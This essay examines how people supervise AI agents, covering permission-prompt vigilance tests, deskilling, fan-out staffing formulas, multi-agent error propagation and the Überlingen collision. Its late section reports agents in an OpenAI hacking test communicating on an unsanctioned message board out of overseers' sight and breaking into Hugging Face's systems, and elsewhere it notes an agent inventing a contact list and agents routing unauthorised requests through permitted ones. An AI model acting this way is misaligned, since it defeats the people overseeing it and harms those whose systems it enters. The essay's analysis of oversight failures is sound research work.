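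Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a large test of how well people keep watch. Anthropic, which develops the coding agent Claude Code, hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so nothing harmful could happen.

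The testers caught the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6 per cent. They caught about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

The decline, which looks like a vigilance decrement, accounts for few of the misses. If the testers had kept up their early rate of 17 per cent, they would have caught about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143, or 36 of the 910 they missed. They were missing most of the dangerous commands from the start, before they had much time to get tired. They may have already been in the habit of approving prompts, failed to understand the commands, or cared more about finishing the coding task.

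Anthropic does not report how many testers saw the dangerous command late in a session, or whether its timing was random. If the timing was not random, the testers who had already approved 50 prompts when they saw the command may have been quicker and less careful from the start, and the decline would partly reflect which testers got that far.

The test doesn't report how often the testers rejected safe commands, so it doesn't show how well they could tell dangerous commands from safe ones. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code reject about 3 per cent of permission prompts in ordinary work. If the testers rejected safe commands at the same rate, their sensitivity (d′) would be about 0.8 overall and about 0.2 after 50 prompts, which is close to guessing. These figures are rough because they combine data from two groups of people, and because users sometimes reject a command for reasons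 other than danger.

Anthropic takes the 97 per cent approval rate as a sign that many users click through without reading. That rate alone is weak evidence, because nearly all the commands are probably safe and a careful reader would approve them too. The planted command is much better evidence. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes. These rejections may reflect users' preferences rather than errors they found, but they do suggest that users were reading the plans.

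Many users no longer see some or all of the approval prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without asking, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Asking for approval more often may therefore lead people to turn off the prompts.

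The company was testing its own product and published the result to support replacing most of these prompts with an automatic check, which caught far more of the same commands, so it had an interest in a low human score. Given the sample size, chance alone would move the 13.6 per cent by only about two points either way, but the test conditions could easily have moved it more. The testers worked in a special environment, not on their own projects, so they had no files or customers to lose and knew less about what a command might damage. Developers working on their own systems might do better. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which would tend to make people more careful.

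Independent research on developers is consistent with this result, though it measured something different. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites Dhanorkar and colleagues, who found that experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The developers also became distant from the code they had to review and found even simple problems hard to fix. They were both complacent and out of the loop, whereas the permission prompt mainly tested whether people noticed one bad command. The silent-defect experiment, which had no connection with Anthropic, found a catch rate of 39 per cent, but its participants had several minutes for each task and were warned that the automatic checks were incomplete.

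### Losing the skill to take over

A distracted operator can start paying attention again within seconds, but one who has forgotten how to run a cooling plant by hand cannot relearn it during an emergency. Lisanne Bainbridge made this problem central to her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Operators keep a skill by using it, and automation takes away most of their chances to do so. They then have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which usually demands more skill than normal running.

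*The ironies of human factors* explains Bainbridge's argument that supervisors need skill for monitoring as well as manual control, because without it they would not know what to look for and would be of no use if they had to take over. She concluded that a more advanced control system makes the operator's contribution more crucial. She also noted that operators often get little support for the tasks that designers could not automate.

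Bainbridge also noticed that the first operators of an automated plant rely on skills they learned when they ran it by hand. People may therefore seem able to supervise the new system well until those operators retire. The first people to supervise coding agents are in a similar position, since most of them learned to program without such agents.

Medicine provides one of the few direct measurements of what happens to experienced people when a machine does part of their work. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced a system to mark possible growths on the video during bowel examinations. They compared examinations done without the system in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least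 one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4 per cent of 648 after it.

The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation, though the size of the effect is uncertain. The larger problem is that this observational study compared two periods, and something other than the AI may have changed between them. Other researchers responded that the centres had carried out many more examinations in the second period, including those with AI, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. Patients may also have differed in ways the researchers could not fully adjust for.

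Even if the AI did cause the drop, the doctors had not necessarily lost a skill. Three months is a short time to forget something they had done thousands of times. They may have come to expect a mark on the screen and searched less actively without it, much as the people with a steady program paid less attention to the dials. Such a habit might disappear after a few weeks without the system, whereas a lost skill would need retraining. To tell which had happened, researchers would have to follow the doctors after the system was removed. The result also does not show that patients did worse overall, since it leaves out the examinations in which the AI was on.

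Mitchell and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion from the wider literature, that overseeing agents degrades the abilities that oversight needs. They call their work a position paper and report no experiment of their own. Some of the evidence they cite is only distantly related to supervision. For example, early research found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but connectivity during writing doesn't measure how well those people could later check an essay or write one unaided. Their use of Bainbridge's argument is more persuasive, because a supervisor whose agent writes all the code loses the practice needed to repair it.

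They also suggest that poor oversight could make later agents worse. Developers commonly train language models on people's feedback, so if tired or complacent supervisors approve bad work, the next model may learn to produce more of it. This is plausible, but how much it matters depends on which approvals a company uses for training and how it filters them.

Beginners may be more at risk than experienced people, because they could learn a job alongside an agent and never acquire the skill to do it alone. Researchers could not detect this by comparing beginners' work before and after the agent arrived, as the colonoscopy study did, because beginners have no earlier work to compare. They would have to compare beginners with people who trained without an agent, and in programming such people may soon be hard to find.

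## How many agents can one person supervise?

In nearly all the experiments described so far, each person supervised one machine. Employers often want one person to supervise several. Suppose the company that runs the cooling plant owns five more like it and wants a single operator to supervise all six cooling agents.

### Neglect time and interaction time

Robotics researchers have a formula for this. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long an agent works acceptably with nobody attending to it. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person then needs to put it back on course. Each agent therefore takes up a share IT / (NT + IT) of the person's time. Fan-out, the number of agents one person can keep usefully at work, is the number of such shares that fit into the whole:

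FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

If each cooling agent runs well for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention, it takes up 4 minutes in every 24, or a sixth of the operator's time. The formula gives 20/4 + 1 = 6 agents. While one agent runs alone for 20 minutes, the operator can visit the other five for 4 minutes each. The "+ 1" is the agent the operator is visiting.

Doubling the neglect time to 40 minutes would raise the fan-out to 11, and so would halving the interaction time to 2 minutes. But changing one can affect the other. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that accepts instructions in formal logic and then works alone for a long time, but writing the instructions might take so long that its user gains nothing. They also point out that a robot can be neglected for longer if it drives more slowly, but this doesn't help a user who needs the task done quickly.

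Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* tested the idea with simulated robots searching a maze. Eight people competed for cash prizes, each with 18 robots available, and the researchers counted how many robots were moving at any moment. The average was 1.5 with robots that stopped at the first obstacle, 2.9 with robots that could bounce off obstacles, and 5.1 with robots that could plan a path around nearby obstacles. In a maze with fewer obstacles, the average for the path-planning robots rose to 9.1. Fan-out therefore depends on the task as well as the robot. It also depends on the person's motivation. In earlier trials without prizes, some paid volunteers kept few robots busy although they could plainly have managed more.

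Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by giving a robot a random goal and timing it until it got stuck. The results were consistently too high, partly because users redirected a robot early when they saw it heading for a dead end, and partly because they did not trust it with distant goals. Olsen and Wood then switched to activity time (AT), the time from one command until the robot stops making progress or gets another command, and used FO = AT / IT. This formula has no "+ 1" because a robot can also be active while its user is attending to it.

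More recently, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, divided neglect time into how long a robot can manage alone and how long the person thinks it can. They found that the two most common older models both overestimated fan-out, and that actual fan-out fell further below its upper limit as the gap between the two times grew. A second study, *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025), confirmed that the new model was more accurate on a different task. By the simple formula, an operator who returns after 8 minutes to an agent that could have run for 20 can manage only three agents. One who returns after 40 minutes could manage eleven, but each would have been off course for 20 minutes.

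### Waiting for attention

The first formula also assumes that agents need help in strict rotation, and that the person notices immediately. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added a wait time (WT):

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

Wait time is the time an agent spends in a queue while the person deals with another, plus the time before the person notices that it needs help. Before helping an agent, the person also has to work out again what it was doing. Cummings and Mitchell count that as part of interaction time, but the formula gives the same result either way. If all these delays add 4 minutes to each visit, the operator's fan-out falls from 6 to 20/8 + 1 = 3.5.

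The formula treats the wait as a fixed number, but queues get longer as agents are added. The table shows what happens if the cooling agents need help at random, with the same averages of 20 and 4 minutes, and the operator notices every call at once and takes them in order. (The calculation uses exponentially distributed times, the usual choice in queueing theory.)

| Agents | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait in the queue | Agents running well without attention, on average |
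|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 2.6 minutes | 3.0 |
| 5 | 72% | 4.0 minutes | 3.6 |
| 6 | 81% | 5.7 minutes | 4.0 |
| 8 | 93% | 10.4 minutes | 4.6 |

Going from four agents to eight adds only 1.6 agents that are running well at any moment. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people's performance got significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. By that standard, the operator should supervise four agents, or five at most.

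In one experiment, 12 people, most with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. The drones flew their routes by themselves, but the operators had to change plans when targets or threats changed, which happened 7 times in one half-hour session and 13 times in the other. Once an operator had selected a drone with a problem, dealing with it took 82 seconds on average. When drones had to queue, they waited 35 seconds on average. When an operator overlooked a problem while doing nothing else, the average delay was 264 seconds. These oversights caused 63 per cent of the total delay in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one.

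Including the waits lowered the estimate of how many drones one person could control in the harder session by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the display. The 36 per cent drop came with the most automated version, in which the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Another version highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended changes to the schedule. Its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they overlooked drones in trouble, and they could not control even four drones effectively.

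Only three people used each version, so the comparisons between displays are weak. Everyone had four drones throughout, so the lower capacities are calculated rather than observed. The large share of unnoticed problems is the more useful result for anyone supervising agents. A faster operator or a shorter queue would not have helped those drones, because the operators didn't know they were waiting.

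### Silent errors and shared failures

Neglect time ends when an agent's performance drops below an acceptable level, so a supervisor can measure it only if the drop is visible. Olsen and Goodrich saw this difficulty even with simple robots. A robot that approaches its target quickly can look effective while it drives into a dead end it will have to back out of.

Agents built on language models can go wrong long before anyone can tell from the result. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced 95 failed runs of systems in which several such agents worked together. The original fault typically entered 18 per cent of the way through the run, and the visible symptom appeared after a further 67 per cent. A deviation was flagged in only 31 per cent of the runs, although 72 per cent contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure.

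An AI model did the tracing and rated its confidence as high in fewer than half the cases. Human annotators had separately marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and in 37 of those the model placed the origin of the failure earlier. Some of that difference is expected, because the annotators looked for the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. The study covers only failed runs, so it does not show how often agents fail.

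Silent errors can make the formula's estimate far too high. Suppose a coding agent appears to work well for an hour at a time and then needs 4 minutes of attention. Its supervisor would calculate a fan-out of 16. If the agent actually goes wrong after 12 minutes, the right figure is 4, but the supervisor can learn this only by checking the work more closely.

Closer checking takes time, which lowers the fan-out again. Suppose an agent delivers a function like those in the silent-defect experiment every 10 minutes. The formula gives a fan-out of 1.9 if the supervisor takes as long as the average successful attempt (10.8 minutes), and 2.7 if the supervisor takes as long as the average unsuccessful one (5.8 minutes). The successful attempts included repairs, so the true gap is probably smaller. A supervisor can always increase fan-out by checking less carefully, and an employer who judges supervisors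 by the number of agents they run will reward this. For example, the cooling operator who cuts each visit from 4 minutes to 1 could apparently look after 21 agents.

The formula also fails when agents need help at the same time. If all six cooling agents call at once, the last waits 20 minutes while the operator deals with the other five, and the average wait is 10 minutes. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* reports that a system malfunction in Wuhan, China, stopped at least 100 driverless taxis in the middle of the road. At 4 minutes per car, one person would have taken more than six and a half hours to clear them.

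AI agents that never communicate can still fail together, because they may run on the same model, receive the same faulty update or depend on the same outside service. The average neglect time can look excellent until this happens, so an employer who sets staffing by the average needs a separate plan for simultaneous failures. Six cooling agents that are all wrong about river silt may keep operating, whereas driverless cars can at least stop.

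### Which agent to look at next

A supervisor with several agents has to decide how often to look at each. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) lists allocating attention as the main problem in overseeing agents, whereas conventional software needed only commands. Long before AI agents, Sheridan asked in 1970 how often a supervisor should sample a process, given that each look takes some effort and information goes stale between looks. The psychologist Neville Moray later argued that nobody can call a supervisor complacent without first working out how often an ideal supervisor would look.

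A simple model shows what the answer depends on. Suppose each check takes *c* minutes, the agent makes a serious error λ times an hour on average, and every hour that an error goes unnoticed adds *k* minutes of repair work. If the supervisor checks every *T* hours, an error waits *T*/2 hours on average, so the cost in minutes per hour is

c/T + λkT/2

The time spent on checks and repairs is lowest when the interval between checks is T = √(2c/λk). With a 4-minute check, one error in 50 hours and 60 minutes of repair for each hour of delay, the best interval is about 2.6 hours. Checks and repairs then take 3.1 minutes an hour for each agent, so 19 agents would fill the supervisor's time, even without queues. An agent that makes errors four times as often needs checking only twice as often, because the best interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the error rate.

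That calculation assumes that every check reveals any error present. If a check catches only 40 per cent of errors, close to the rate in the silent-defect experiment, the best interval falls to 1.3 hours and the number of agents to 9. Even this is optimistic, because it treats each check as an independent 40 per cent chance of catching the error. A supervisor who misses an error because they don't know what to test will probably miss it again at the next check.

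Regular checks make sense if errors arrive at a steady rate. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, start from the opposite idea, that one error makes the next more likely. In one of their examples, a coding agent tried to read a file at the wrong location, although an earlier search had found the right one. Later it reported that a setup step was missing, although it had already inspected code that showed the step. In simplified form, they write the rate of errors at time *t* as

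λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ)

Here μ is a constant background rate, the tᵢ are the times of past errors, and φ is the extra risk each one adds, which fades with time. Yan and colleagues found that including this memory of past errors improved predictions on two sets of agent records, one with 78 coding sessions and the other with about 9,000 separate decisions. They describe this analysis as exploratory, and the coding sessions contained only 52 errors.

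They then used a simulation to work out when a person should take control of a project from an agent and when to hand it back. Under their method, the person is more likely to take over after a cluster of errors. As time passes without errors, the person checks less and becomes more likely to hand the work back. In the simulation, this method did better than leaving either the agent or the person in charge throughout.

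Yan and colleagues base this result on the assumptions that the person sees every error promptly and knows its type, and that checking makes further errors less likely but not less serious. They also assume that the person is reliable but expensive and that every handover has a cost. They exclude emergencies, which may need an immediate override. The result is very sensitive to the costs in the model. In runs that began with the agent in charge, raising the fixed cost of the person's time from 25 per cent below the standard value to 25 per cent above it cut the share of time under human control from 76 per cent to 14 per cent. A manager would therefore need quite precise estimates of these costs to derive a staffing rule from the model.

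The first assumption is the most doubtful for AI agents. If errors are silent, an hour with no detected errors may mean that the agent is working well or that the supervisor has missed something, and the method relaxes supervision in both cases. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that delays in detection could let errors accumulate and might make longer supervision worthwhile. Their model also covers only one person, one agent and one project, and they leave open how to divide attention among several connected agents. Still, the advice to watch an agent more closely after it makes a mistake seems sensible, and it takes little effort to follow.

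### One assistant for 43 driverless cars

The best-known staffing ratio comes from driverless taxis. According to *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per assistant, far above any fan-out in the drone and maze experiments.

The two kinds of figure measure different things. Waymo's assistants give advice when a car's driving system requests help with how to proceed, rather than monitoring the cars continuously, and the system can accept or reject that advice. The 3,000 cars are the whole fleet, including any that are parked or charging, so the number of working cars per assistant is lower. The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis* later put Waymo's fleet at 4,000 cars, but there seems to be no newer public count of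 assistants with which to update the ratio.

Converting the ratio into a workload requires knowing how often the cars ask for help and how long each answer takes. Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often their cars ask for help, and all seven refused to say, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Waymo's cars drive over four million miles a week. If each request took one minute and the assistants were busy 70 per cent of the time, they could handle one request for every eight miles driven. The published figures are therefore compatible both with cars that hardly ever need help and with cars that need it more than once per ride.

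The senator's report is critical and treats reliance on assistants as a sign that the cars are less autonomous than advertised, but it shows how much the assistants' job varies. Tesla's assistants may drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour, and can hardly attend to another car while doing so. The report also describes a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an assistant gave it incorrect information, although all seven companies had said that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

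Waymo's arrangement can support a high ratio because the car does the monitoring and determines when to request help. This removes most of the unnoticed waiting that dominated the drone experiment, provided that the car detects when it is in trouble. It sometimes fails to. Engadget reports that Waymo issued a recall after several of its taxis drove into flooded streets, and nothing prompts a car to request help if it misclassifies a flooded street as passable. An office that gives one person 43 coding agents based on Waymo's ratio would be assuming that the agents request help when they need it, and that they can do something as safe as pulling over while they wait.

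### The missing measurement for AI agents

Nobody appears to have published a comparable measurement for people who run several coding agents at once. The experiments on silent defects and permission prompts show how well people check an agent's work, but they didn't vary the number of agents. Usage figures could show how many agents developers keep open, but not how many they supervise well.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, relate the problem to the span of control, the management term for how many workers one manager can effectively direct. They consider it crucial to establish how many agents an expert can reliably oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. They give no number for any kind of work, but research on human organisations suggests that it will vary with the goal and the field. They expect critical tasks to justify closer and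 more expensive oversight.

Fan-out measures how many agents stay busy, but an acceptable span also depends on how many errors get past the supervisor, so fan-out cannot fill this gap. Directing agents in groups may keep more of them busy but also let more errors through. In three experiments for the dissertation *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, Perkins (2025) found that people needed to command robots in groups to supervise large numbers of them, but then saw less of what each robot was doing and had less control over it.

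An experiment to find how many agents one person can acceptably supervise would give similar supervisors two, four or eight agents doing real work, plant a few silent errors in that work, and measure how many errors the supervisors caught and how much work got done. It would also have to make all the agents fail at the same time at least once. The test with the planted permission prompt was a similar experiment with more than a thousand people, so the method is practical. A company could run a smaller version on its own staff before deciding how many agents to give each person.

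## What changes when the agents also act on one another?

The fan-out formulas assume that agents need the operator's time but have no effect on one another, which is often wrong. A coding agent may start several others to work on parts of a job, and one agent's output then becomes another's input. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, uses "multi-agent system" for any group of agents that can affect what the others do or know. They can do this by sending messages, or just by reading and writing the same files.

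The company with six cooling plants could therefore have a multi-agent system without planning one. If all six agents read and update the same maintenance log, a mistaken entry by one can mislead the other five. In mid-2026, Reid and colleagues consulted people in insurance, finance, online marketplaces and other businesses, and found that few organisations deliberately connected their agents, except through coding tools that start their own helpers. They noted that agents working for different people might still interact through shared documents, calendars and code.

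Checking each agent separately does not establish that the group is safe. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe output 43 per cent of the time by using two language models together, but less than 3 per cent of the time by using either model alone. Groups of agents also fail when nobody is attacking them.

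### A planner, an executor and a checker

Suppose the company replaces the cooling agent at one plant with three agents. A planner reads the instruments and the log, then writes a plan for the weekend. An executor carries out the plan by changing the equipment settings. A checker compares the executor's report with the plan and tells the operator whether the work is done.

On Friday the planner finds a log entry about cleaning the standby exchanger in March, but overlooks that the entry is from last year. It records the exchanger as clean in the plan, although the exchanger is full of silt. The executor switches to it, and the checker confirms that the switch matches the plan. An operator who examined the executor and the checker would find that both had done their jobs, and their work would make the planner's mistake look like an established fact. Richard and colleagues describe this kind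 of error as gaining authority from each agent that relays it.

Barrak measured this effect in a similar chain of planner, executor and critic. Reid and colleagues report that a flawed plan at the first step was the strongest single predictor of failure, and that the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received.

The checker could read the log for itself, but this helps less if it tends to make the same mistakes as the planner. Suppose each misreads the log for one plan in ten. Both will be wrong on one plan in a hundred if their mistakes are independent, but on ten in a hundred if they always misread the same entries. In the second case, the operator will see them agree every time. Real models fall in between. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per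 cent of the time.

An error can be even harder to remove once it is in a shared record. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a workspace. In mid-2025 an agent running OpenAI's o3 model invented a contact list of 93 people and asked another agent to look it up. The second agent created an empty file with the list's name. Other agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them there was no list, and each lost more than eight hours before a person stopped the search. The error spread even though the agents ran on models from different developers.

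Agents' outputs can also conflict when neither agent has made a mistake. Suppose the planner schedules cleaning of the main exchanger for Saturday morning, assuming production will be running at nine-tenths of the full rate. The executor has a standing instruction to make up lost production whenever the tank is below 39 degrees. On Saturday the tank is at 38.5, so the executor returns production to the full rate while the main exchanger is out of use. A checker that compared each action with its instruction would pass both.

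In a military example that Richard and colleagues invented, three agents separately plan a force's supplies, strikes and intelligence gathering. Each plan is sound, but the three assume different positions and times for the same units. Staff officers used to have a chance to notice such conflicts when they coordinated their plans, so handing the coordination to a machine also removes a check.

In other cases, one agent fails to pass on information that another needs. The operator tells the planner on Friday that the standby pump is away for repair. The planner allows for this, but the plan it gives the executor specifies only a minimum water flow. When the flow drops on Sunday, the executor tries to start the missing pump. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which roughly a third of the failures in multi-agent systems came from poor coordination between agents, such as withholding information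 or not asking for clarification.

Giving every agent all the information is not safe, because some of it may be confidential. In another study that Reid and colleagues cite, models that summarised meetings between several parties leaked private information about 40 per cent of the time, despite explicit instructions to protect it.

### More messages than anyone can read

The operator could try to catch all these problems by reading what the agents send one another. With *n* agents, the number of pairs that might communicate is

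n(n − 1) / 2

Three agents make 3 pairs, six make 15 and twelve make 66. If each pair exchanges one message every ten minutes and the operator needs 30 seconds to read it, three agents produce 9 minutes of reading an hour and six produce 45. A seventh agent brings the total to 63 minutes, more than the operator has. In most working systems the reading grows more slowly because the agents communicate mainly through a coordinator, but the operator still has to do it on top of the work that fan-out measures.

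The operator may not know how many agents there are, because some agents can start others. Reid and colleagues warn that if a person shuts down the agent in charge, the agents it started may keep running unsupervised.

When there is more activity than people can review, approval can become automatic. Richard and colleagues imagine an officer who approves a machine's proposals to reassign military units. The number of proposals depends on how fast the machine produces them, not on how many officers are on duty, and the officer has the least time for each when events are moving fastest. As with the permission prompts for coding agents, a high approval rate does not show whether anyone is reading the proposals, so Richard and colleagues want a record of which ones officers reject and why.

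### Two instructions over Überlingen

People can be part of the same kind of failure. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on the two aircraft. In *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German air accident investigation bureau (BFU) reconstructs the last minute from flight recorders, radar data and radio recordings.

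Both aircraft were at 36,000 feet, and one controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Each also had a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which coordinates with the system in the other aircraft so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. The controller's radar screen did not show this advice, so he could learn of it only if a pilot told him.

| Time (UTC) | Controller | Tupolev | Boeing |
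|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | Starts telling the Tupolev to descend quickly | | |
| 21:34:56 | | Crew starts to descend; TCAS advises a climb | TCAS advises a descent |
| 21:34:58 | | | Crew starts to descend |
| 21:35:03 | Repeats the instruction | Crew acknowledges it | |
| 21:35:10 | | | TCAS advises a faster descent |
| 21:35:19 | | | Crew reports the TCAS descent by radio |
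| 21:35:24 | | TCAS advises a faster climb | |
| 21:35:32 | | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction. A copilot with no duties on that flight pointed out that the TCAS command was to climb, and the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his instruction to descend. He also told the crew that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was approaching from the left.

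The aircraft collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both descended. Either plan would probably have kept them apart if both crews had followed it. Under the controller's plan, the Boeing would have stayed level and the Tupolev, which had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision, would have passed roughly that far below it. Under the TCAS plan, the Tupolev would have climbed while the Boeing descended.

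The controller could not have known about the conflict when he first gave his instruction, because the TCAS advice came as he was finishing it. When he repeated the instruction, the advice was seven seconds old, but no pilot had mentioned it. The Boeing's crew reported their descent only 13 seconds before the collision.

The BFU named two immediate causes. Air traffic control noticed the danger too late to ensure the required separation, and the Tupolev's crew descended against the advice of TCAS. It also found deeper causes in the Swiss air navigation company, which had for years tolerated a single controller working at quiet times of night while a colleague rested, and in the rules on TCAS, which were "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory". According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, ambiguous international rules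 had led national regulators and equipment manufacturers to interpret the required procedures differently.

The International Civil Aviation Organization has since made explicit that pilots must follow TCAS advice to climb or descend even if it contradicts the controller's instruction, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports such advice, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. Even under this rule, the controller may still depend on the pilot's report to learn of the advice.

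The rule is simple because there are only two sources of instructions and everyone knows in advance how they can conflict. The cooling plant's operator could similarly decide that cleaning an exchanger takes priority over making up lost production, but only after realising that the two might clash.

### Agents that were meant to be isolated

In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI test of hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's agents are meant to stay isolated from one another in most training and testing. Anyone who relied on that isolation would have expected to supervise many separate attempts at separate tasks.

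In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to send one another more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

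Spot checks of individual agents could easily have missed the communication. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents in this series of tests. If there were 20,000, the 1,200 on the message board made up 6 per cent. A supervisor who examined ten agents at random would have had a 46 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 1,200. The chance would have been lower if there were more than 20,000 agents.

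Reading all 70,000 messages and files at 30 seconds each would have taken about 580 hours, which is nearly five people reading day and night throughout the period. Wijk and colleagues had the same problem afterwards with about 1,300 very long records of individual agents' work. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, though they describe those agents as often unreliable. Their data also left out a small part of the activity, so their totals are approximate.

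People had seen signs of trouble well before July, so the volume of messages does not explain why the response was so late. In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports, based on the company's technical report, that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the alert to agents using the message board but decided the test did not need to stop.

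OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July after an outage. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents' communication mattered. Their repairs accidentally erased the board, but testing resumed and the agents had a new one by 8 July. The larger intrusion into Hugging Face began on 11 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI began investigating after another alert on 19 July and linked it to the intrusion the next day, about eight weeks after its team had first seen the message board. Willison (2026) adds in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and was told they had already been cancelled.

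The human supervisors therefore had much the same problem as the planner and the executor, since one team had information that another needed. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. But alerts are easier to judge once the outcome is known, and on-call staff probably see many that turn out to be harmless.

In June the test continued because nobody decided to stop it. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI will now alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and automatically pause work if the problem remains unresolved. The pause should happen even if the people on duty underestimate the problem.

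The investigation is strong evidence that supposedly isolated agents can communicate on a large scale without the people in charge understanding what is happening. METR accepted free use of OpenAI's models but no payment, and OpenAI supplied the data and could remove confidential details from the report. The incident does not show how often ordinary workplace agents would do the same, because OpenAI was testing hacking ability with reduced safeguards and many of the agents involved had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended.

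### What the supervisor has to watch

When several agents are connected, the supervisor has to watch what passes between them as well as what each one does. This includes checking whether agents that should be working separately are communicating at all. At OpenAI, a person who read only the authorised channels would have missed the message board. The evidence that supervisors need to watch messages is mostly observational, and comes from this incident and the studies of failed multi-agent systems.

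Shared records need similar attention, because the supervisor has to know where an entry came from and whether anyone has verified it. AI Village provides only one real example. Richard and colleagues extend the point to a hypothetical naval officer who takes over a watch and inherits a machine's picture of nearby ships. The machine has mixed its own inferences with what the sensors detected, and the officer cannot tell which is which. The software has not changed, so nothing prompts anyone to test it again.

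Each agent's plan may look fine by itself, so the supervisor has to compare the assumptions behind different agents' plans to find conflicts. The Überlingen investigation shows in detail how two sources of instructions can together produce a disaster. It applies to AI agents only by analogy, because it concerns a controller, two crews and a system with fixed rules. The two examples that do involve AI agents, the cooling plant and the military plans, are invented.

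The supervisor also has to know which agents are allowed to give orders to which others. Reid and colleagues warn that an agent without permission to do something may ask another that has permission, and the second may treat the request as properly authorised. For example, if only the executor is allowed to change the production rate, the checker could still get it changed by asking the executor.

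Authority can also shift without anyone deciding that it should. In another of Richard and colleagues' scenarios, a machine changes priorities across several levels of command as a campaign develops. It may be responding correctly to new intelligence or misreading what the commander wants, and its output looks the same either way. The commander can tell the difference only by knowing which assumptions led to the change.

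The arguments about military authority rest mainly on reasoning. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and interviewed about a dozen experts, but ran no experiments. They identify human supervision as a problem and leave assessing it to later research. Even the experimental work on coordination looks weak. They cite a finding that, for seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effects were smaller than the normal variation between runs.

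Reid and colleagues likewise base their account of overloaded reviewers mostly on established research into fatigue and excessive trust in automation. Those problems will probably get worse as the number of agents grows, but a company would have to test its own reviewers to find out when. Reid and colleagues suggest giving reviewers a sample of completed work and asking them to reconstruct what happened, why it happened and where someone could have stepped in. The company could then count the handovers between agents that the reviewers missed.

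## What does the work now ask of the supervisor, and who answers for the result?

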